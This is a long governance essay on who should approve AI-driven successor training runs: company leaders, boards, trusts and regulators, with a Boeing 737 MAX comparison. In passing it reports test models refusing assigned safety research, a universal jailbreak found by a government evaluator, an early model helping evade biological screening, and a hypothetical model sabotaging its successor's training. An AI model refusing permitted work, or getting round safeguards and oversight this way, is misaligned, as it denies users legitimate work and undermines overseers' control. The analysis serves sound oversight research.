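| Company leaders | Complete, but mostly through summaries | High | Little beyond what is public |
| Directors | What management shows them | Varies, seldom specialist | Little |
| Safety staff | Detailed and often first-hand | High | Little |
| National regulator | What the law or the developer allows | Depends on whom it can hire | Several developers at once |
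| International officials | What governments and developers pass on | Depends on whom members send | Widest, if members cooperate |

Leaders of a frontier developer could learn almost anything about a training run, but they mainly lack time. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal in charge of too many activities approves many projects she would have rejected had she looked into them. Directors have even less time and usually see a project late. Aghion and Tirole give the example of directors who must rubber-stamp a company's annual report because they did nothing until the documents arrived. A board that wanted real authority over a training run would have to start asking questions while the plan was still being written, probably with its own technical advisers.

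Safety staff are best able to judge the evidence because they have the best combination of access and skill. However, they can usually see only their own company's models. If a similar training method had caused trouble at a rival, a regulator that supervised both firms might be the only potential approver to know.

Public bodies can build real expertise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government's science department, tests frontier models before and after release. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses, with the models' cyber safeguards disabled to show what they could do. This is difficult work, and it would be respectable coming from a developer's own security team.

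In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. They confirmed no sabotage attempts, although two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, often refused to do the research. An approver would want this kind of test when deciding whether Model A should help build Model B. But developers have since replaced the tested models with much more capable ones, and AISI had access to the pre-release version only because Anthropic was collaborating with it.

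An approver may have the skill to check a model but lack the access to do so. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a method that broadly gets around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not run proper tests on the final version and so could not confirm the fix.

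A case from the autumn went better, mostly because the tester got to see the repaired model. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported preliminary findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of dangerous biological orders. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version, which refused every such request, and SecureBio tested it before the release on 17 November.

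Both cases concern models that already existed. At the start of a training run there is no Model B to test, so a public evaluator would have to judge a plan, and doing that takes internal knowledge that outsiders mostly lack. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting on matters such as the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, and how companies allocate their computing power. A regulator with that information could at least tell when a developer's plan was unusual. The US agency CAISI would probably need more staff to do this for every large run, since OpenAI's proposal already allows for missed deadlines.

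Expertise about AI also goes out of date quickly. Of the 50 findings that Queen and Zou retested, 44% had largely disappeared in current models and another 34% had weakened. If an agency hired excellent people but gave them no access to new models, their knowledge would be outdated within a year or two.

This problem would be worse for international officials, who would get their information from governments that had got it from companies. They might also have less reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole show that when several principals share the benefit of a good decision, each is tempted to leave the investigating to the others, and the total amount of checking can fall. Having more investigators can outweigh this effect if each can do only a limited amount. An international body with its own inspectors would probably know more than a council of national delegates who rely on other people's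 reports.

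## Company leaders approving their own successor models

American law requires no licence for a training run, so company leaders make the decision at the leading US developers. They can see more of the project than any other possible approver, but they also gain more than almost anyone else from approving it. The case for leaving the decision with them depends on whether their knowledge outweighs this conflict of interest.

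### The rules the companies wrote for themselves

Three voluntary documents set out how leaders are supposed to decide. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could cause severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took its current form in July 2026, covers catastrophic risk. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out in September 2025.

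| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the case | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which recommends | In-house experts, who draft a Risk Report | Staff, who write a safety case |
| Who decides | "Leadership" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |
| When the decision comes | Before deployment, and during development only for the most dangerous models | Every three to six months, when a Risk Report is ready | Before release, and before large-scale internal use of models that cross a research threshold |

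Someone inside the company always gives the final approval. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, for instance, is an employee who carries out the company's scaling policy, interprets it in unclear cases and approves relevant development decisions. The boards of OpenAI and Anthropic normally oversee these decisions or hear about them, but do not make them.

All three companies set thresholds for automated AI research, but at very different levels. At OpenAI, a model reaches "High" when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it is a superhuman research scientist, or when it has improved models by a generation in a fifth of the time it took with 2024 methods and sustained that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of one generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four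 weeks at that speed.

Anthropic has two tests, and meeting either is enough. The first is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is whether AI capabilities are improving at double the normal rate, or two years of progress in one, plausibly because of automation and in a way that suggests further acceleration. If computing and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, effective computing grows 9-fold, and a year at double the rate would bring 9 × 9, or 81-fold, growth. Google DeepMind also has two levels, one for AI that has substantially accelerated progress and one for AI that could fully automate any Google team working on improving AI.

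METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. That rate is close to Anthropic's threshold but would be far from OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic itself judges whether it has crossed its threshold, and crossing it makes an external review compulsory for any heavily redacted Risk Report.

None of the three documents requires anyone to approve an ordinary pre-training run before it begins. At OpenAI, a model that reaches the High threshold for self-improvement needs tighter security, but nobody has to decide whether it may work on its successor. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's policy is to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

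Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but the report can come after the research has started. Suppose Model B starts working on Model C on 1 August, and on 10 August Anthropic concludes that B poses significantly more risk than earlier models. The company then has 30 days, until 9 September, to publish an analysis. By then, B could have been working on C for more than five weeks, though the company's voluntary 14-day wait could shorten that time.

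OpenAI has since moved closer to approving individual runs. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, would require staff to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜淑情 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for approving a training run. The training team makes a safety case, arguing that the run is safe. Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately, and the team has to respond. The file then goes to a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Whoever leads the run is held accountable for the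 safety case in their performance review. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

These would be vetoes over training itself, which is more than the 2025 framework offers. Executives of the company that wants the model would still hold them, and because the vetoes apply to reinforcement learning, the company would already have paid for pre-training by the time anyone used them.

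Existing law doesn't fill this gap, at least judging by OpenAI's response to that law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules. It covers models in external use and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for anything that goes further.

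### What became of the promise to pause

The strongest rule in any of these documents was in the 2023 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and Anthropic has since dropped it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A later revision, made before 2026, added some flexibility, allowing the company to reduce the risk in the meantime if safeguards were missing.

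In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and it stopped promising to take the industry-wide measures alone. Its reason was a collective action problem, in which each company does what makes sense for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

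Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable of automating research as its own. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that the model is safe, and Anthropic can't yet match them. Neither covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is probably the situation its leaders are most likely to face. As a safeguard, the policy requires the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to also approve the Risk Report if comparisons with rivals play a major role in the decision to go ahead.

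Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company has that freedom, though, and it gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to.

OpenAI had already loosened its own rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the framework, OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the rival's release, find that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

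The February change was one of the complaints behind a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised on 18 November 2026. Its signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web covered the statement that month in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. By 24 November, the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers included computer scientist Judea Pearl and psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. The statement is evidence of wide distrust of the company but gives little indication of who the signers would rather have in charge.

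Anthropic's published reasoning for the February change is also its best defence against the charge of racing. If a careful company at the frontier makes the whole field safer, staying there is part of being careful. But any developer could say this, sincerely or not, and outsiders can't easily check it. Anthropic's leaders are also poorly placed to judge whether it's true, because their company's reason for existing depends on it.

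### The argument from conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists when someone with a duty to judge on behalf of others has a personal stake that could sway the judgement. The conflict exists even if the person judges well. That is why judges step aside from cases involving their relatives, without anyone having to show that they would be unfair.

The argument against company leaders as final approvers has four premises:

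1. Leaders gain when they approve a successor model.
2. They bear only a small part of the harm if the approval is a mistake.
3. Stakes like these bias people's judgement and what they report.
4. No check inside the company cancels the bias.

If all four hold, the final decision should belong to someone else.

In the earlier example of a blind approver, a run with a 70% chance of being good was worth approving only if the harm of a bad run was less than about 2.3 times the benefit of a good one. A leader who gets a larger share of the benefit than of the harm may accept more harm than that. Suppose the leader receives a share *s* of the benefit and suffers a share *t* of the harm, and let *L* be the harm as a multiple of the benefit. A leader who cares only about personal results would approve the run if 0.7*s* is greater than 0.3*tL*, or if *L* is less than about 2.3 × *s*/*t*. If *s* is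 ten times *t*, the leader would approve a run whose possible harm is 23 times its benefit.

Real leaders also care about other people, so their limit would fall between 2.3 and 23. If *s* and *t* were equal, there would be no conflict, however rich the leader was.

Company leaders usually gain from approving a successor model, and the sums can be enormous. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its first day of trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. At that valuation, someone who owned 1% of the company would have $17.5 billion in shares, and would lose $1.75 billion if a six-month delay to the next model cut the share price by a tenth. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Fortune reported in October. This weakens the financial motive a good deal, but not the wish to win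 or the belief that one's own company is the safest place to build powerful AI.

Company leaders can also benefit from withholding approval. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, arguing that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused training. Its head of safety systems, chief futurist and head of ethics had all recently left. A company can't build a successor without its researchers, so leaders have some selfish reason to be careful. That reason holds only as long as staff are hard to replace, and AI-driven successor training is an attempt to replace much of their work.

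Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. After a data leak or a failed product, the company pays and its leaders may lose their jobs, but no company could pay for more than a small fraction of the damage from a catastrophe that killed people around the world. An AI that killed everyone would kill the chief executive too, but the chief executive would lose no more than anyone else and would have had far more to gain from taking the chance. Some people would accept a 1% risk of death for a fortune and a place in history, but that doesn't give them the right to accept it for other people.

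Nobody has measured whether leaders' stake in these decisions biases their judgement at a frontier developer, but the decisions leave a lot of room for bias. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that its models had crossed its threshold for automated research was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It clarified the threshold in April, and in July it revised it again so that a constant or slowing rate of progress wouldn't count as crossing it, even if AI were making progress much faster than it would be without AI.

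The July change has a reasonable explanation, since the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, not steady progress. But the people who would have to act on the threshold also redefined it, and a reader outside the company can't tell whether they did so for that reason or for their own convenience.

Anthropic seems to accept that financial and personal ties can bias external reviewers. Its policy bars them, and anyone above them in their organisation, from having a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. No such rule applies to the chief executive, who makes the final decision on the same report. Applying one would in practice mean that someone else had to make that decision.

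Anthropic and OpenAI both have several internal checks that could counter this bias. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one board member. OpenAI's dissent report is a good idea because it makes disagreeing someone's job. These measures make it harder to hide a problem from colleagues, and a leader who knows that 200 people have read the evidence is likely to be more careful with it.

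However, they depend on employees being willing to speak, and the company controls those employees' careers. A week after OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. All three worked on safety, and Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. They said their dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts as they had before. They were describing their own firing, and other accounts of it exist, so the letter is weak evidence about who was right, but it's better evidence that some staff saw a risk in dissent.

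The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the Preparedness team's work among other teams while preparing to sell shares to the public (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said its leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Even by OpenAI's account, management decides how to organise the people who check its models.

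The fourth premise is still too strong. Checks may reduce a bias without eliminating it, which could be good enough for a modest risk. For a run that might cause a catastrophe, *L* is so large that even a small remaining bias could lead to a very bad approval.

### What leaders can say for themselves

The best argument for keeping company leaders involved is that they know the project best. An outside approver with perfect incentives but little understanding might do worse, by approving a bad plan or blocking a good one. This is a weaker argument for giving leaders the final decision, because a rule can require them to share what they know with whoever makes it.

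Leaders also point to liability and reputation, which raise *t*, the share of the harm that falls on them. Both work best for harms that are small enough to pay for and easy to trace. A customer who loses money because of a faulty model can sue. But if a model quietly sabotages its successor's training and the damage appears two generations later, it may be impossible to prove which approval was at fault.

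The third reply is that companies publish findings against themselves. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the effect on safety minimal. OpenAI's disclosures in the summer of 2026 were much more damaging to the company.

In early August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, which it hadn't yet released. It made the announcement within a day of reaching that conclusion. On 18 August, it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Besides the two-week training pause, the company was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that its models were behaving as intended. It had also expanded its monitoring, which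 used about 20% as much computing as the model use it monitored. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they're expected to pause the activity. Axios reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future.

So leaders can refuse approval for their own projects, at real expense, while rivals keep working. OpenAI's later conduct is less reassuring. Its 2025 framework called for it to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI was still planning the update. Some Astra work was already running under new security requirements that the company had written over the previous weeks, though many other jobs remained paused. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to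 Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for releasing it.

Those safeguards may have been adequate. But the same leaders decided when to stop, what would count as safe enough, and when the work had met that standard, all in under a month and with a valuable model waiting. Publishing a problem lets outsiders see that a decision is coming but gives them no part in making it.

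### The Boeing comparison

In US aviation, a manufacturer's own staff do much of the work of approving its aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that each new design is safe, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to act on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of bad data from a single sensor.

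Parts of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX, published in September 2020, can be used to test the four premises. Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and it had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to present MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, as a minor change. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds, and the company didn't tell the FAA about the test result.

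In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the employees authorised to act for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority, but Boeing had much of the real authority.

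After the deaths, Boeing's board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, and he left with about $62 million in pay and pension benefits. In 2021, the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Boeing suffered heavy legal and reputational damage, but the prospect of it hadn't been enough to prevent the mistake.

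The comparison with aircraft certification has several weaknesses. American air travel became extremely safe over decades in which manufacturers' employees did certification work, so two crashes don't show that self-approval usually fails. Engineers also understand aircraft far better than anyone understands large AI models. The FAA had detailed written standards, and a well-informed outsider could have found the central mistake in MCAS with a simulator. There might be nothing comparable to find at the start of a training run, so an outside approver would have more trouble catching a dangerous plan for Model B.

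The remaining difference makes the AI companies' position worse. Boeing's authorised employees acted for a public agency, the FAA, which could take back the work and refuse the certificate. After the crashes, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve those employees individually and made it an offence for managers to interfere with them. No agency has delegated the approval of training runs to OpenAI's chief scientist or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and none can take it back.

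## Boards, trusts and controlling shareholders as approvers

A company's directors can take a decision away from its chief executive without a new law. Whether they would be good approvers of successor training depends largely on what they are told and who can replace them.

### What a board can do, and what it usually does

OpenAI and Anthropic, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts the board in charge of a company's business. The directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them at any time. Each director may see company records for any purpose connected with the job, so managers couldn't lawfully hide the safety case for a training run from a director who asked for it. The board can also pass a resolution reserving decisions to itself. Most boards do this for the annual budget, large acquisitions and the issue of new shares, and a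 developer's board could add training runs above a certain size at its next meeting.

Boards seldom require their own approval for individual technical steps. The directors of a drug company, for example, typically approve its research budget and leave the design of each trial to its scientists. Most directors have other jobs and meet every month or two, while an AI developer makes technical decisions every day.

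Anthropic seems to follow the usual pattern. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) traces control from the shareholders to a board that supervises management, and then to the executives and staff who decide how to train the models. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, had seen no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that would send a decision about releasing a dangerous model to the board.

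### The duty of oversight

Directors who leave technical decisions to managers must still keep themselves informed about serious risks. Delaware lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach this duty if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting such risks to them, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Either way, shareholders who sue must show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

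Few claims succeed, but courts have let some proceed. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products killed three people. The court let the claim go ahead because the board had no regular process for hearing about food safety, which was "mission critical" to the business. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

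Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, published in March 2026, applies these cases to AI that improves itself. The argument covers any system that makes lasting changes to how it learns, gets better at making them with each cycle, and needs little human approval. A logistics company's routing agent that rewrites its own code overnight might qualify, so the category is wider than full recursive self-improvement, which frontier developers haven't reached.

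On this view, directors have to make sure that managers log the system's changes to itself, put a person in charge of approving the important ones, and report to a board committee. Directors don't have to understand the technology. If Model A rewrites part of the code that trains Model B, directors who never asked whether anybody records such changes may have failed to set up proper oversight, though this alone probably wouldn't prove bad faith. A claim would be much stronger if the directors had gone ahead with switching off the logs after staff warned them that this would make the system impossible to monitor.

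No court has yet applied directors' duty of oversight to self-improving AI, and Delaware judges have been cautious about applying it to software. They dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, whose hacked software let attackers into several US federal agencies, because the shareholders hadn't alleged specific facts showing bad faith. Stanford Law School therefore advises company lawyers to present self-improvement to the board as a matter of safety and legal compliance, since courts are more forgiving about business risks. California's SB 53 makes this easier for developers of the largest models by requiring them to report on catastrophic risks from internal use.

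The Caremark duty could make a board better informed, but it wouldn't make the board an approver. Directors who read a thorough report on a risky training run and voted for the run in good faith would have met the duty. A claim for breach also belongs to the company, and shareholders bring it on the company's behalf, so outsiders harmed by a model couldn't use it.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

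The best-known test of a board's power at a frontier developer began on 17 November 2023, when four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making company, and its directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

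Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return. The directors instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 staff signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned (Fortune, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Staff also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

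Late on Tuesday 21 November, the company announced an agreement to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on with two new members.

The OpenAI board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned its decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority, but the staff and Microsoft had much of the real authority because together they could have rebuilt the company elsewhere. The board weakened its position further by explaining so little that employees had almost nothing to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares.

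The episode is weaker evidence about how a board would fare if it refused a training run. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Refusing one run for three months, with published reasons, is also a much smaller step than firing a popular chief executive, and some staff would probably support it. But if the chief executive ignored the refusal, the board's main remedy would be dismissal, which would put it back in the position it was in during November 2023.

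A company whose AI systems did most of the research could better survive a staff walkout. That would strengthen a board against rebellious staff, but it would equally strengthen a chief executive whom the staff were trying to restrain.

### What OpenAI's foundation can stop

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove every director.

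The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has, on paper, the strongest safety powers of any board-level body at the five companies discussed here. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general obtained another unusual commitment, which requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

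The committee can veto a release, but Altman or someone he designates makes the decision. For successor training, this veto comes late, since Model B would already be at work on Model C before its release. The committee might argue that its power over safety procedures also lets it restrict a training run or internal use, but the agreement is explicit only about releases.

It's also unclear how independent the foundation is from the company it controls. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has tried to reduce the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends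 the company's board as an observer without a vote. The foundation therefore has at least two directors who can judge technical evidence and have no vote on the company's board.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, described the arrangement before the company went public in November 2026. Anthropic too is a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

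| Holder | Votes on ordinary shareholder matters | Directors it can elect |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Four of seven |
| The seven co-founders, through one shared "Class F" share | 50.1% | The other three |
| Public shareholders and others with Class A shares | 49.9% in total | None, unless the founders are deadlocked |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners with Class N shares | None, except where the law requires | None |

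The trust has five seats for trustees, who hold no shares in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, and each serves a one-year term that can be renewed without limit (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders' share has no claim on profits. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use it, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, which in effect lets the public decide. The share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The trust's power has no end date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the founders' share ends, which would make a sudden takeover of the board harder.

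Suppose this board voted on whether to start training Model B, and the directors split according to who had elected them. The four chosen by the trust could refuse the run by 4 votes to 3, but if one of their seats were vacant, the vote would be tied at 3 to 3. In early October, loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that a trust seat had been empty since May and that the chief executive could break ties. The chief executive could therefore have approved a run that the trust's directors would have refused with all their seats filled.

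The example assumes that the run reaches the board, but Anthropic's published scaling policy usually leaves the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trustees are further removed from the decision. Anthropic (2026) calls the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but according to the company's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They mainly choose directors and give advice, though they also receive advance notice of some important actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model (loops).

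Days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described a trust that could block major decisions under undisclosed rules. The clearest case is its authority to approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparisons with rivals, the argument a company in a close race would be most tempted to use. However, management writes the reports, so it has a lot of influence over whether the comparisons play a large enough role to require the trust's approval.

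Whether the trustees would use their power is harder to predict. They include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the head of a global health charity, a national security expert and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair. The trustees are well qualified to notice that a chief executive is hiding something, but less qualified to find a flaw in a training plan.

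Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees have their own class of shares, which carry votes on only a few matters. If he is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal part in a contest like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when staff overrode the board by threatening to leave.

Outsiders would find it difficult to make the trust do its job. To enforce the trust agreement in court, a shareholder or group would need 10% of the relevant votes, held for at least a year and throughout the case (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). About a third of the company's stock carries no votes, so at the first-day valuation of $1.75 trillion, a holding with 10% of the votes would be worth around $100 billion. Large funds could combine to reach that threshold, but members of the public worried about a training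 run couldn't.

### Who controls Google, Meta and xAI

At the other leading American developers, control belongs to individuals.

| Developer | Who can choose most of the directors | Does that person run the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Google (owned by Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | No, but both are directors |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Yes |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Elon Musk | Yes |

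Page and Brin hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg had roughly 60% of Meta's votes in 2025 but owned a much smaller share of its stock. Musk holds most of the votes in SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026.

At Meta and xAI, the board can refuse a training run only for as long as the controlling shareholder tolerates it, because Zuckerberg or Musk could replace directors who voted against him. The board and the chief executive are therefore close to being a single approver, with the conflict of interest that company leaders have. Google is a little different, since Page and Brin could overrule the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, without giving up a project of their own, though they still own billions of dollars' worth of Alphabet stock.

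Control by one person removes some pressure. Zuckerberg could pause a training run for a year without worrying that investors would vote him out, which most chief executives couldn't do. But that control equally protects someone who wants to go faster.

### Nearer than a regulator, dependent on management

The case for boards as approvers is mostly practical. A board already has the legal power, can question any manager immediately, and can see plans while staff are still writing them. It can ask to review any training run that worries it, so it doesn't have to define AI-driven training in advance. Its authority also covers the company's work in every country. A regulator would probably need years to gain all these powers and might never gain some of them.

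Directors also have reason to look beyond the next product, because they are responsible for the company as a whole, including its survival, which a disaster caused by a model would threaten. A common objection is that directors of most companies owe their duties to the shareholders, who want the product. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, argues that a board's power to fire a chief executive doesn't extend to delaying the next training run unless the board answers to something other than the share price.

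Delaware law gives a board room to refuse a dangerous training run. Courts there rarely second-guess informed directors who have no personal stake in a decision. If sued for refusing, the board could argue that a catastrophe would ruin the company too, and it would almost certainly win. The pressure to approve comes instead from the stock that directors often own and from whoever controls the votes, who can replace them.

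Becoming a public benefit corporation doesn't remove this pressure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that this legal form lets directors weigh the public interest without making them accountable to the public for doing so. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike the balance. Anthropic created the trust to fill that gap. In 2023, the lawyers who designed it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that the trust would start with one director out of five and gain a majority over time. It now has that majority.

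Insulating a board from shareholders also has drawbacks. Unilever, the consumer goods company, had accepted an independent board at its ice-cream brand Ben & Jerry's. A political dispute over the brand in 2021 led to boycotts, and Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the following months, though other factors probably contributed. One critic complained to Fortune that the board's members "could do whatever they wanted" and that nobody could easily remove them. An approver of dangerous training runs needs some protection from removal, but that would also protect trustees who blocked a safe and useful model for bad reasons.

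Money may matter more than legal duties when a board decides whether to delay a launch. Sharma suggests that before a launch, a board should ask the finance chief to model whether a 90-day delay would cause a financial crisis. Anthropic's published figures allow a rough version of this test. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. If the payments are spread evenly, about $17 billion would fall due in 90 days. The company kept roughly $117 billion from its share sale and would still earn money from its existing models, so its directors could afford to delay a launch for that long.

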